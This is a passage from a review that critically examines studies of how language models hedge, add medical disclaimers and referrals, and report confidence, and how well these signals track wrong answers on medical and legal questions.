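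Y also excludes answers without a marker. A model could get 30 of 100 answers wrong, put a weakener on two of the wrong answers and a strengthener on ten of the right ones, and use no marker in the rest. Its Y would be 1, even though 28 of the 30 errors had no hedge and the AUROC for its weakeners was only 0.53.

Small samples can also distort the results for confidence stated as a percentage. Ulmer and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The average gap reached 44 percentage points in the worst case. If a model gives a percentage in only a few answers, one wrong answer at 95% can account for much of a gap that size.

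The list of markers adds more noise. It counts "likely" and "I believe" as strengtheners, although many readers would take them as hedges, and includes "probably" only as part of "probably not". The search ignored capitalization, so it could have counted "May 1945" as a weakener and "Will Smith" as a strengthener.

The grading was also lenient. An answer counted as right if it matched the reference answer exactly, shared enough of its wording, or a small OpenAI model graded it correct. Any wrong answer that passed one of these checks would make a real link between markers and errors look weaker.

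The paper's text does not give confidence intervals or the counts behind each value. The change in how often models expressed certainty is therefore better supported than the claim that the link between certainty and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed.

### Changing the subject also changes the difficulty

In a second experiment, the same models answered 100 questions from each of several subjects in the exam collection MMLU. Their use of words and percentages again varied greatly between subjects and between models, and so did how well it matched correctness. The results for each subject appear only in charts, and the text gives no separate Y for medicine or law.

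This experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of topic than the comparison of social settings does about the effect of setting, because if a model hedged more on law than on geography, the law questions might have been harder for it. Comparing hedge rates across topics for correct answers only would help to settle this.

Difficulty affects Y less directly. If a harder subject doubled the number of wrong answers in both rows of the table, Y would stay the same. A difference in Y between subjects could therefore mean that the markers tracked errors better in one subject than in another. But with only 100 questions per subject, and markers on only some of the answers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

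A model can hedge rarely even when it is often wrong. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers. Even if all the hedged answers were wrong, about 89% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

Training may help explain this. Ulmer and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' finding that reward models, which score answers during training, gave hedged statements negative scores and scored plain ones higher.

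They also suggest that models copy the habits of particular kinds of text. They counted markers in news articles, research papers, Reddit comments and old books, and found that the mix differed. Markers that were common in these texts also tended to be common in the models' answers, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.33 to 0.53. This is weak support for the explanation, because words such as "will" and "can" are common in almost all English writing, so some correlation would exist even if the models had no habits specific to a subject. The comparison also covers types of text rather than subjects such as medicine or law.

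### The same probability with different stakes

Researchers can also separate the setting from the chance of error by giving a model the probability and asking it to choose the words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, did this with nine models, most of them small. They generated predictions with ten levels of likelihood and ten levels of uncertainty, and showed the models 100 sample values from each prediction. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty.

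The same predictions appeared in six contexts: floods, cancer and a severe allergic reaction to a drug (high stakes), gambling (medium stakes), and restaurant recommendations and hikes to see the northern lights (low stakes).

The main score is the share of prediction pairs in which the model gave the stronger phrase to the higher value. It covers only pairs described with different phrases, and ties in value count as half. The score is reduced if the model used only some of the seven phrases. For example, a model that used four would have its score multiplied by log 4/log 7, or 0.71.

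| Model | Score for likelihood | Score for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Context changed the scores of most models, although the values behind the predictions were the same. The changes had no consistent direction, and higher stakes didn't systematically raise or lower the scores. Context had little effect on GPT-5.4. When describing uncertainty, all the models relied on middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed.

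This is some evidence against a general rule that models handle probability words worse in medicine. It is weaker evidence on whether they are more cautious there, because the score depends on the order of the phrases. If a model described every cancer risk one step lower than an equal probability in a restaurant recommendation, with "likely" in place of "very likely", the order would stay the same, and so would the score unless a phrase dropped out of use. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that models may use more cautious language for medicine and floods, but they don't test this possible explanation.

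When the models' phrases were compared with the probabilities that experts assign to them, GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average and the other eight models by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood. Repeating the comparison for each context could show whether the wording changes with the stakes.

The contexts also differed in more than severity, since the cancer prompt made the model a doctor deciding whether to start chemotherapy and the flood prompt gave it no role. When the researchers supplied the likelihood instead of leaving the model to work it out, the scores varied less between contexts but didn't improve.

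The task also differs from ordinary hedging, in which a model qualifies its own answer. Here, "unlikely" describes a flood or a tumour that another system has predicted. GPT-5.4 can evidently match words to a number it has been given, but that doesn't mean it can estimate its own chance of error.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, which found that models were less likely to explain what a medical probability meant when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious, even though neither changes the probability.

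### A test that expects hedges on contested topics

Some tests of hedging reward a model for hedging on contested topics. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCO, an automated method that searches for patterns in a model's behaviour and limits the share of false findings. In one of the paper's five tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash looks for contested topics on which GPT-4o mini answers without hedging. The sample questions include whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies.

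The instructions assume that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67% of the time, so a topic counts as a problem if more than 33% of the answers have no hedge. Madras and colleagues don't derive the 67% from data. A program counts hedging words but doesn't check whether the answer is correct, and one "may" anywhere in a long reply is enough for the reply to count as hedged.

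DISCO reported an average of 12.0 patterns per run, and 11.7 of them held up when the researchers retested them with new questions. GPT-4o mini therefore omits hedges on a variety of contested topics. The number of patterns depends on how long the search runs and how finely it divides the topics, so the count doesn't measure how often the model omits hedges overall.

Asking GPT-4o mini about its own habits worked much worse. Each run produced an average of 7.5 patterns, of which fewer than one held up.

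It's reasonable to expect a model to hedge on questions that experts haven't settled. If they disagree about why Bronze Age societies collapsed, stating one cause as fact is overconfident even if it later turns out to be right. But a model could meet this expectation by adding "may" to every claim about seed oils, even the undisputed ones. Readers could then tell from its hedges that the topic is contested, but not which claims are doubtful. An AUROC for errors would also be hard to calculate, since contested questions have no agreed answers to grade against.

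A matching test on settled questions would at least detect a model that hedges everything. Madras and colleagues describe the task as part of a set covering both controversial and settled topics, but they print instructions only for the controversial ones. Training a model only to meet the 67% target would encourage it to hedge according to topic.

### Few studies of hedging in legal answers

Few studies seem to compare hedging in right and wrong legal answers. Sadi and colleagues had only nine answers to full legal questions, and the CaseHOLD results from Liu and colleagues concern markers that the prompt requested. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also uses CaseHOLD, but it tests whether models decline to choose when the correct holding is missing. A model that always gave an answer would fail that test even if it wrote "possibly" each time.

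Research on legal accuracy shows why a single hedge rate for law would be hard to interpret. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) compares answers about two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law.

| Model | Accuracy, GDPR | Accuracy, Saudi law | Fabrication, GDPR | Fabrication, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 89% | 29% | 2% | 53% |
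| GPT-OSS | 91% | 32% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini | 93% | 46% | 0% | 42% |

The language of the question made little difference. On questions designed to tempt the models into inventing a citation, they invented one 30% of the time in English and 31% in Arabic. The study attributes the gap between legal systems to how much of each the training data contains.

As with the GE questions in the MRI study, hedges could predict errors well here without separating right from wrong answers about the same law. If GPT-OSS answered the same number of questions on each law and hedged every Saudi answer and no GDPR answer, the hedges would cover 88% of its wrong answers and 26% of its right ones, giving an AUROC of 0.81.

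The Saudi law and the GDPR would make a good test of unprompted hedging, because they cover nearly the same subject but models' error rates on them are very different. If models hedged no more often on the Saudi law than on the GDPR, that would be strong evidence that their hedging depends on the broad subject and not on the risk of error.

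## Medical disclaimers and referrals: do they follow urgency, audience or error?

Answers to medical questions often include advice to see a doctor, whether or not they contain a hedge. This advice, or a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor", may depend on how serious the symptoms sound, who is asking, or how likely the answer is to be wrong. Researchers have good evidence about urgency and audience but know much less about error, because most studies that count disclaimers and referrals don't check whether the answers are correct.

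### Stronger referrals for more urgent symptoms

Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, tested four models on questions patients had sent to online doctors. They screened 1,000 questions and kept the 227 in which someone described undiagnosed symptoms, wanted advice and hadn't yet seen a doctor in person. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of these as low urgency (online advice is enough at first), 110 as intermediate and 40 as high.

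The models gave 908 answers, and GPT-4o graded each by its strongest caution. The grades were no caution (1), a general disclaimer (2), advice to see a doctor if the symptoms persist or get worse (3), unconditional advice to see a doctor (4) and advice to see one urgently (5). About 97% of the answers scored 3 or higher, meaning they at least mentioned seeing a doctor.

| Model | Urgent referrals (step 5) | Urgent referrals on low-urgency questions | Answers at steps 1 to 3 | Answers at steps 1 to 3 on high-urgency questions |
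|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 2 | 27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87 | 9 | 26 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 52 | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51 | 2 | 58 | 1 |

All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent questions, and the trend was statistically significant in each, so they don't attach the same referral to every medical question. Low-urgency questions made up about a third of the total but received 15 of the 213 urgent referrals. They would have received about 72 if the models had ignored urgency.

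Referrals matched urgency only loosely, though. GPT-4o gave an urgent referral on at most 21 of the 40 high-urgency questions. Sonnet gave 87 urgent referrals, so at least 47 went to people whose symptoms the raters didn't consider highly urgent. Across the four models, at least 57% of the answers to low-urgency questions told the person outright to see a doctor. The 57% figure may be too high, because GPT-4o, when grading the answers, chose step 3 less often than the doctors who graded a sample of them.

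Reis and colleagues didn't assess whether the medical advice was accurate. A model could misdiagnose a rash and still refer the patient with the right urgency, or explain it correctly and send the patient to hospital unnecessarily. The study therefore shows that referrals follow urgency to some extent, but not whether they are also more common when the advice is wrong.

### The same symptoms, a different person asking

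*Curbside Chatbots*, the audit of mental health advice, presents each of its 19 cases in three versions: a clinician's terse note about a patient, a caregiver's account of a loved one, and a hurried message from the person with the symptoms. The models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and gave disclaimers in 14%. In answers to clinicians, the figures were 66% and 6%.

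All 41 models referred clinicians less often than patients, but the gap varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 advised 95% of patients and 24% of clinicians to consult a professional, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised 94% and 93%. Some gap makes sense, since a psychiatrist asking about a patient is already a professional. The clinician versions also named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, compared with seven of the patient versions and six of the caregiver versions, and people who don't know what is wrong with them have an extra reason to see a professional.

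Lisdexamfetamine gives clearer evidence that a model's caution can depend on the audience even when its opinion doesn't. It is the only medicine the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what to do, the models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. In the same audit, 29 of the models also rated treatments for the same descriptions on a scale from −3 to +3. Twenty of these models never recommended the drug to patients in their open answers, yet they rated it +2.2 when answering patients and +2.0 when answering clinicians.

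The models also described the drug differently depending on the audience. When they mentioned it to clinicians, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 answers. They did so in only 4 of 265 answers to patients and caregivers, and 191 of those 265 mentioned a prescriber instead. The models' ratings suggest that they were no less sure about the drug when answering patients, although a patient who noticed the vaguer wording might conclude that they were.

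Disclaimer use, described in the audit as "a house style", depended far more on the model than on the condition. Rates ranged from 7% of answers for bereavement to 14% for depression, but from 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Referrals varied more by condition, from 64% for ordinary stress to 96% for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but they didn't closely follow severity. Answers about a first episode of schizophrenia included a referral 83% of the time, compared with 91% for chronic insomnia.

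These referral rates are approximate. An AI judge found referrals in 85% of a sample of answers and human coders in 74%, and the human coders often disagreed with each other. These disagreements are unlikely to explain the 29-percentage-point gap between audiences. But the audit has no answer key, so it can't show whether referrals or disclaimers were more common on bad advice.

### Why the counts range from 1% to 97%

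Sharma and colleagues seem to contradict these findings. They posed 500 medical questions from web searches, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, although the 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure from four.

Most of the contradiction arises because Sharma and colleagues counted disclaimers but not referrals. An answer that ended "please see your doctor today" had no disclaimer by their definition, but would reach step 5 on Reis and colleagues' scale.

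Wang, Chen and Sheng (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B*, counted disclaimers and referrals in answers from ChatGPT-3.5. Of all answers, 61.4% included a recommendation to see a doctor or other health care provider, but only 10.8% of answers about clinical practice included a disclaimer that ChatGPT wasn't a doctor or couldn't diagnose.

Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 questions that doctors had answered on a telehealth website. GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 58%.

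The study has no disclaimer rate for the doctors. Burns and colleagues looked for statements that the writer isn't a doctor or isn't giving medical advice, which a doctor would be unlikely to make. Counting referrals would have allowed a fairer comparison. The doctors seemed to show caution in another way, since their first replies often consisted of questions about the patient's history. The chatbots also asked questions, but rarely waited for a response before answering.

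| Study | Models | Disclaimers | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 61.4% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Four models from 2025 | 0.97% | Not counted |
| Burns and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10% | Not counted |
| Burns and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues | Four models | Not counted separately | 97% |
| *Curbside Chatbots* | 41 models | 11% | 85% |

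Differences in definition don't explain all the variation in the table. Sharma and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a few months before Burns and colleagues did, and found disclaimers in 2.1% of its answers to medical questions. The two studies defined disclaimers similarly, but Sharma and colleagues took their questions from common web searches, while Burns and colleagues used patients' accounts of their own cases. When Sharma and colleagues showed the same model a chest X-ray and asked "What does my chest X-ray mean?", it gave a disclaimer 68.8% of the time. Gemini may have given more disclaimers when the question was about a particular person.

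Results for medical images vary just as much. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 97% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found none in answers about mammograms from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of back pain, the disclaimer rate was 83% for text questions but 28% for questions with images.

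The decline also hasn't continued in every model family. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' tests, but the newer Grok 4.3 gave them in 47% of its answers in the mental health audit. The audit's 11% average describes few of its models well, because 21 of the 41 were below 2% and a handful were above 40%.

### Whether disclaimers mark the worse answers

Sharma and colleagues compared disclaimers with accuracy, but only for medical images and only between models. Models that read mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). But newer models tend both to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so the correlation could arise even if no model gave more disclaimers on the images it misread.

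Within medicine, disclaimers varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions. Disclaimers were also more common when an image appeared to show more serious disease. GPT-4 Turbo included them in 34% of its mammogram readings overall and in 52% of its readings of mammograms highly suggestive of cancer.

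In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) described ten eye problems, from a stye to a chemical burn, and put each to ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 five times. They judged 50% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's to be potentially harmful. ChatGPT-4o gave disclaimers less often, in 41% of its answers compared with 58% of DeepSeek R1's.

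One study of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek compared, for each of ten eye problems, the share of answers with a disclaimer and the share that could do harm. The published counts give a correlation of −0.51 for ChatGPT-4o and −0.07 for DeepSeek. ChatGPT-4o tended to give fewer disclaimers on problems where more of its answers could do harm, but with only ten problems this could easily be chance.

Whether DeepSeek gave a disclaimer depended almost entirely on which eye problem it was asked about. For nine of the ten problems, it included one in all five answers or in none. All ten of its answers about a scratched cornea and sudden double vision were potentially harmful, but only the five about the scratched cornea had a disclaimer.

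The pattern was so regular that the counts nearly determine the two-by-two table. DeepSeek put a disclaimer on 10 or 11 of its 19 potentially harmful answers and on 18 or 19 of the other 31, which gives an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.50. The sample is small and the researchers judged harm themselves, but nothing in these results suggests that a disclaimer signals a potentially harmful answer.

### Should every medical answer have a disclaimer?

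Sharma and colleagues want developers to put a disclaimer on every medical output and adapt it to the seriousness of the case. Reis and colleagues call a generic disclaimer or referral the "minimum quality standard". Both groups worry that people will mistake fluent text for professional advice.

The safety benchmark in *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models* (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has five policies for answers to patients and 466 test questions generated to go with them. The policy on misdiagnosis and overconfidence requires all outputs to include disclaimers about the model's limitations and to stress the need for a professional evaluation. An AI judge uses the policy to score each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 still counts as safe.

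One example question for this policy asks why someone gets dizzy on standing up quickly. A correct and suitably tentative explanation would break the policy if it had no disclaimer, and adding one would satisfy that part of the policy even if the explanation were wrong. The judge gives a single overall score, so an answer without a disclaimer won't necessarily count as unsafe. But a developer training a model to do well on this test would have a reason to add disclaimers everywhere.

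The main objection is that a warning on every answer can't be used to tell wrong answers from right ones, and a warning on nearly every answer is little better. Suppose 95% of a model's answers to patients included a referral, as in the mental health audit, and a quarter of all its answers were wrong. Even if every answer without a referral were right, referrals would predict errors with an AUROC of only 0.53.

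On simple questions, a compulsory disclaimer may also warn about the wrong thing. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models about 60 low-risk topics, such as the age limits for a vaccine, in many different phrasings. The models almost never relied on disclaimers or avoided the question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But many answers left out useful information, especially when the question used less technical language, and a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" would not tell readers what was missing.

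Models can also give a general caution alongside advice that contradicts it. *MedPRESS* (2026) tested how models respond when a patient keeps insisting on an unsafe belief. Many of the unsafe answers mentioned risks or recommended professional care, but still gave conditional permission, a way to work out a dose or reassurance that care could wait.

Evidence is mixed on whether standard warnings get more people to check with a doctor, which would be a reason to keep them. Reis and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional, and other work that found little effect. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers and found that the link between disclaimers and wanting a second opinion varied across scenarios. The scenarios differed in several ways at once, so the survey can't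 isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

### Why a referral can be right when the answer is right

A better defence of referrals is that they depend on the stakes and who should decide, not on whether a claim is true. If a chatbot correctly tells someone that sudden flashes of light may mean a detached retina, the person needs an urgent referral because the answer is right, so it would be wrong to count the referral as a false alarm.

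Good referrals can score badly when they are tested as predictors of error. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about emergencies, 10 of them wrongly, and 100 about minor complaints, 30 of them wrongly. It tells everyone with an emergency, and nobody else, to go to hospital. The referrals then appear on 10 of the 40 wrong answers (25%) and 90 of the 160 right ones (56%). They predict error worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.34, even though every person got the right advice about where to go.

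This defence doesn't cover a referral that is the same for everyone. If the same advice to see a doctor follows both a question about a stye and one about a chemical burn, neither person can tell from it how soon to go. The defence also gives little support to a disclaimer such as "I am an AI and cannot diagnose", which doesn't mention the stakes.

Referrals should be judged by urgency, with separate counts for people sent to a doctor needlessly and people told to wait too long. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on OpenAI's consumer health tool. They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways. Three doctors independently set the right level of care, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' commentary *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

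The tool recommended too much care in 65% of the non-urgent cases and too little in 52% of the emergencies. The emergencies it underestimated included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. In some emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Counting referrals alone would classify that advice as cautious.

A hedge such as "probably" qualifies a claim that can be false, so hedges should be judged by whether they appear more often on wrong claims than on correct ones within the same topic. The same applies to a referral tied to a particular claim, such as "check this dose with a pharmacist, because I may have it wrong". A general disclaimer is true of every answer the model gives, so it should be judged by whether it changes what people do. If a model adds disclaimers to only some answers, readers may take them as a sign of doubt, so those disclaimers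 should also be tested against error.

One sentence can need both tests. If the person on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, the answer "check with your doctor, but it's probably fine" contains a sensible referral and a dangerous mistake. The error test applies only to "probably fine", because the referral would be just as sensible if the model had correctly said that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding.

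## What models report when asked for their confidence on clinical questions

A chatbot might wrongly tell someone on warfarin that ibuprofen is "probably fine." The model may have no internal sign that the claim is doubtful, or it may have one that its wording doesn't convey. Better wording could help only in the second case. The simplest way to look for an internal sign of doubt is to ask the model how sure it is.

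### Stated confidence on exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. Each question had three wordings, for a total of 1,965. Each model chose an answer and gave every option a confidence score, with the scores adding up to 100%. The table shows six of the models.

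| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong | Average confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 59.0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 53.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 76.4% | 74.5% |

Averaged over all 12 models, confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. According to the abstract, GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 5.4 points, but Llama 3 70B's was 5.9. Four models were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

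These gaps are small next to the spread in each model's scores. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the scores for its right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. If the scores followed bell curves, GPT-4o's AUROC would be about 0.60, and the other models' would range from 0.47 to 0.59. Even GPT-4o's 0.60 is little better than the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for unprompted hedges.

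Omar and colleagues also found that less accurate models tended to be more confident (correlation −0.40, p = 0.001). The averages for the 12 models in their table give a similar correlation, −0.43, but with so few models, one that strong would occur by chance about one time in six. The paper probably got its lower p-value by counting each model's result in each specialty as a separate data point. Choosing a model by its confidence would have worked badly here, since GPT-3.5 averaged 82% confidence but got about half the questions wrong.

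Newer models are better calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. Each model answered and explained its choice, then saw the question and its answer again and rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The table gives each model's accuracy and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

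| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The average error ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A doctor who learned to trust a confidence score of 95 on dermatology questions would trust it too much on public health questions.

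The article gives no AUROC, and low calibration error doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5's accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If it had reported a confidence of 91 for every answer, its average calibration error would have been at most 0.043, lower than its actual error, and its AUROC would have been 0.50. A fixed confidence would also have given each of the other five models a lower calibration error. The comparison is a little unfair, because with only 100 questions per specialty, chance gaps between confidence and accuracy inflate the error of any model that uses several levels of confidence.

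A calibration error of 0.10 can come from underconfidence. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 85% confidence has that error, but it is wrong in only one decision in 20. So Boie and colleagues' further claim, that an error of 0.10 means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, doesn't follow.

### Token probability and agreement between answers

Researchers can also look for signs of doubt that the reader never sees. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a score. For a question with options A to D, the scores ℓ turn into probabilities by the formula

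*p*(A) = exp(ℓ_A) / [exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B) + exp(ℓ_C) + exp(ℓ_D)],

and likewise for the other letters. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If the model writes "A", the token probability of its answer is 61%, but the reader sees only the letter.

Agreement between a model's repeated answers to the same question can be measured without access to these scores. Liu and Cohan used this agreement to judge whether a phrase reflects a model's own confidence, but here the question is whether it predicts medical errors.

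Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams and asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The models typically gave 90 or more, whether or not they were right. The AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability, which did better in every model.

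For each signal, they also found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how many answers fell below each threshold and would therefore go to a human checker.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Stated: wrong flagged | Stated: right flagged | Token: wrong flagged | Token: right flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 74% | 34% | 87% | 21% |
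| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 28% | 10% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 49% | 30% | 83% | 29% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 48% | 45% | 88% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 9% | 5% | 63% | 34% |

Out of 100 GPT-4o answers, 11 were wrong. Someone who checked only the answers with low stated confidence would read 38 and find 8 of the errors. If they checked those with low token probability instead, they would read 28 and find nearly 10.

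These models' stated confidence was therefore poor partly because it didn't reflect the information in their token probabilities. If GPT-4o had hedged exactly the answers below its token-probability threshold, its hedges would have had an AUROC of 0.83. That figure is slightly inflated, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to test them. They also didn't measure unprompted hedges, so GPT-4o's ordinary wording might not have done as badly as the confidence scores it gave when asked.

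Token probabilities ranked the answers well, but a developer would have to translate them into words or adjusted numbers before they could replace the stated numbers. GPT-4o's best threshold was 100% after rounding, so even a probability of 97% signaled a possible error. A person who read it as "97% likely to be right" would miss most of the errors.

Some newer systems, called "decision models", are meant to return usable probabilities. They give a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 1,273 questions and found AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.90. Error rates differed widely between two of the models when they gave their answers a probability of at least 0.90. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, was wrong 1.7% of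 the time (15 of 877), while Solar Decide Flash was wrong 12.8% of the time (96 of 752).

The value of a good warning signal also depends on whether a more accurate model is available. JEV made 149 errors, 134 of them among the 396 answers with confidence below 0.90. Correcting all 134 would leave 15 errors, but someone would have to review nearly a third of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote ordinary text, made 40 errors without any checking.

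The results were similar in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026). Ten of JEV's 12 wrong answers to exam questions in Spanish, and 12 of its 14 in English, had probabilities below 0.90. When a model made only four errors per language, that was too few to assess how well its probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Having too few errors to analyze will become more common as models get better at exams.

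### Specialties, question types and languages

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared stated confidence, token probability and agreement over ten answers, and checked whether these confidence signals work equally well across medicine. Ten open-weight models answered 1,810 questions from six common specialties and five less common fields, writing out each answer and marking the option they chose.

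Testoni and Calixto measured disagreement by the entropy of the ten answers, which is 0 bits if all ten match and about 1.3 bits if six are A, three are B and one is C. Entropy was the best signal overall. Token probability did much worse than in Bentegeac and colleagues' study, probably because Testoni and Calixto averaged it over the whole written answer instead of taking it from a single letter.

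An example in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) shows how averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty. A model wrote a wrong diagnosis beginning with the token "Ant". It gave that token a low probability, but once the token was written, it gave the rest of the term high probabilities. The average was 0.754, which suggests fairly high confidence in the diagnosis.

Testoni and Calixto also tested three OpenAI models, using only the agreement measure. Some of the results for GPT-4.1 are below, with error counts calculated from its accuracy.

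| Field | Questions | Accuracy | Errors (approx.) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 93.9% | 6 | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 145 | 89.5% | 15 | 0.90 |
| Paediatrics | 145 | 89.9% | 15 | 0.84 |
| Neurology | 145 | 87.5% | 18 | 0.75 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 93.2% | 25 | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 130 | 31.2% | 89 | 0.50 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Cardiology had about 15 errors, so its margin of error is roughly 0.1 either way, and neurology's is larger. The result for speech-language pathology is firmer. GPT-4.1 was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, and its agreement with itself did not predict which answers were wrong. If that is typical of the field, hedging based on agreement could not warn readers about wrong answers.

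Another possible explanation is that some of the answers in the key are wrong. All ten open-weight models also scored between 27% and 35% in this field, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although several scored about 90% in others. Errors in the key would cause confident correct answers to be marked wrong, so even a perfect confidence signal would look useless.

Nearly every model did best on questions about definitions, and questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest. Testoni and Calixto found that the signal also separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types, so it tended to be weakest where readers needed it most. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was an exception to the pattern of larger models doing better. It answered only about half the questions in common specialties correctly, but its disagreement marked its errors better than any other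 model's did.

In two models that reason before answering, the reasoning helped predict errors. Testoni and Calixto counted its tokens, the questions the model asked itself and the uses of "Wait". They trained a simple formula to predict errors from these counts on 40% of the clinical questions. On the rest, it did nearly as well as the agreement measure while needing only one answer per question. Longer reasoning was associated with errors in both models. More uses of "Wait" were associated with errors in DeepSeek-R1 70B, but weakly associated with correct answers in s1.1-32B once the formula accounted for length.

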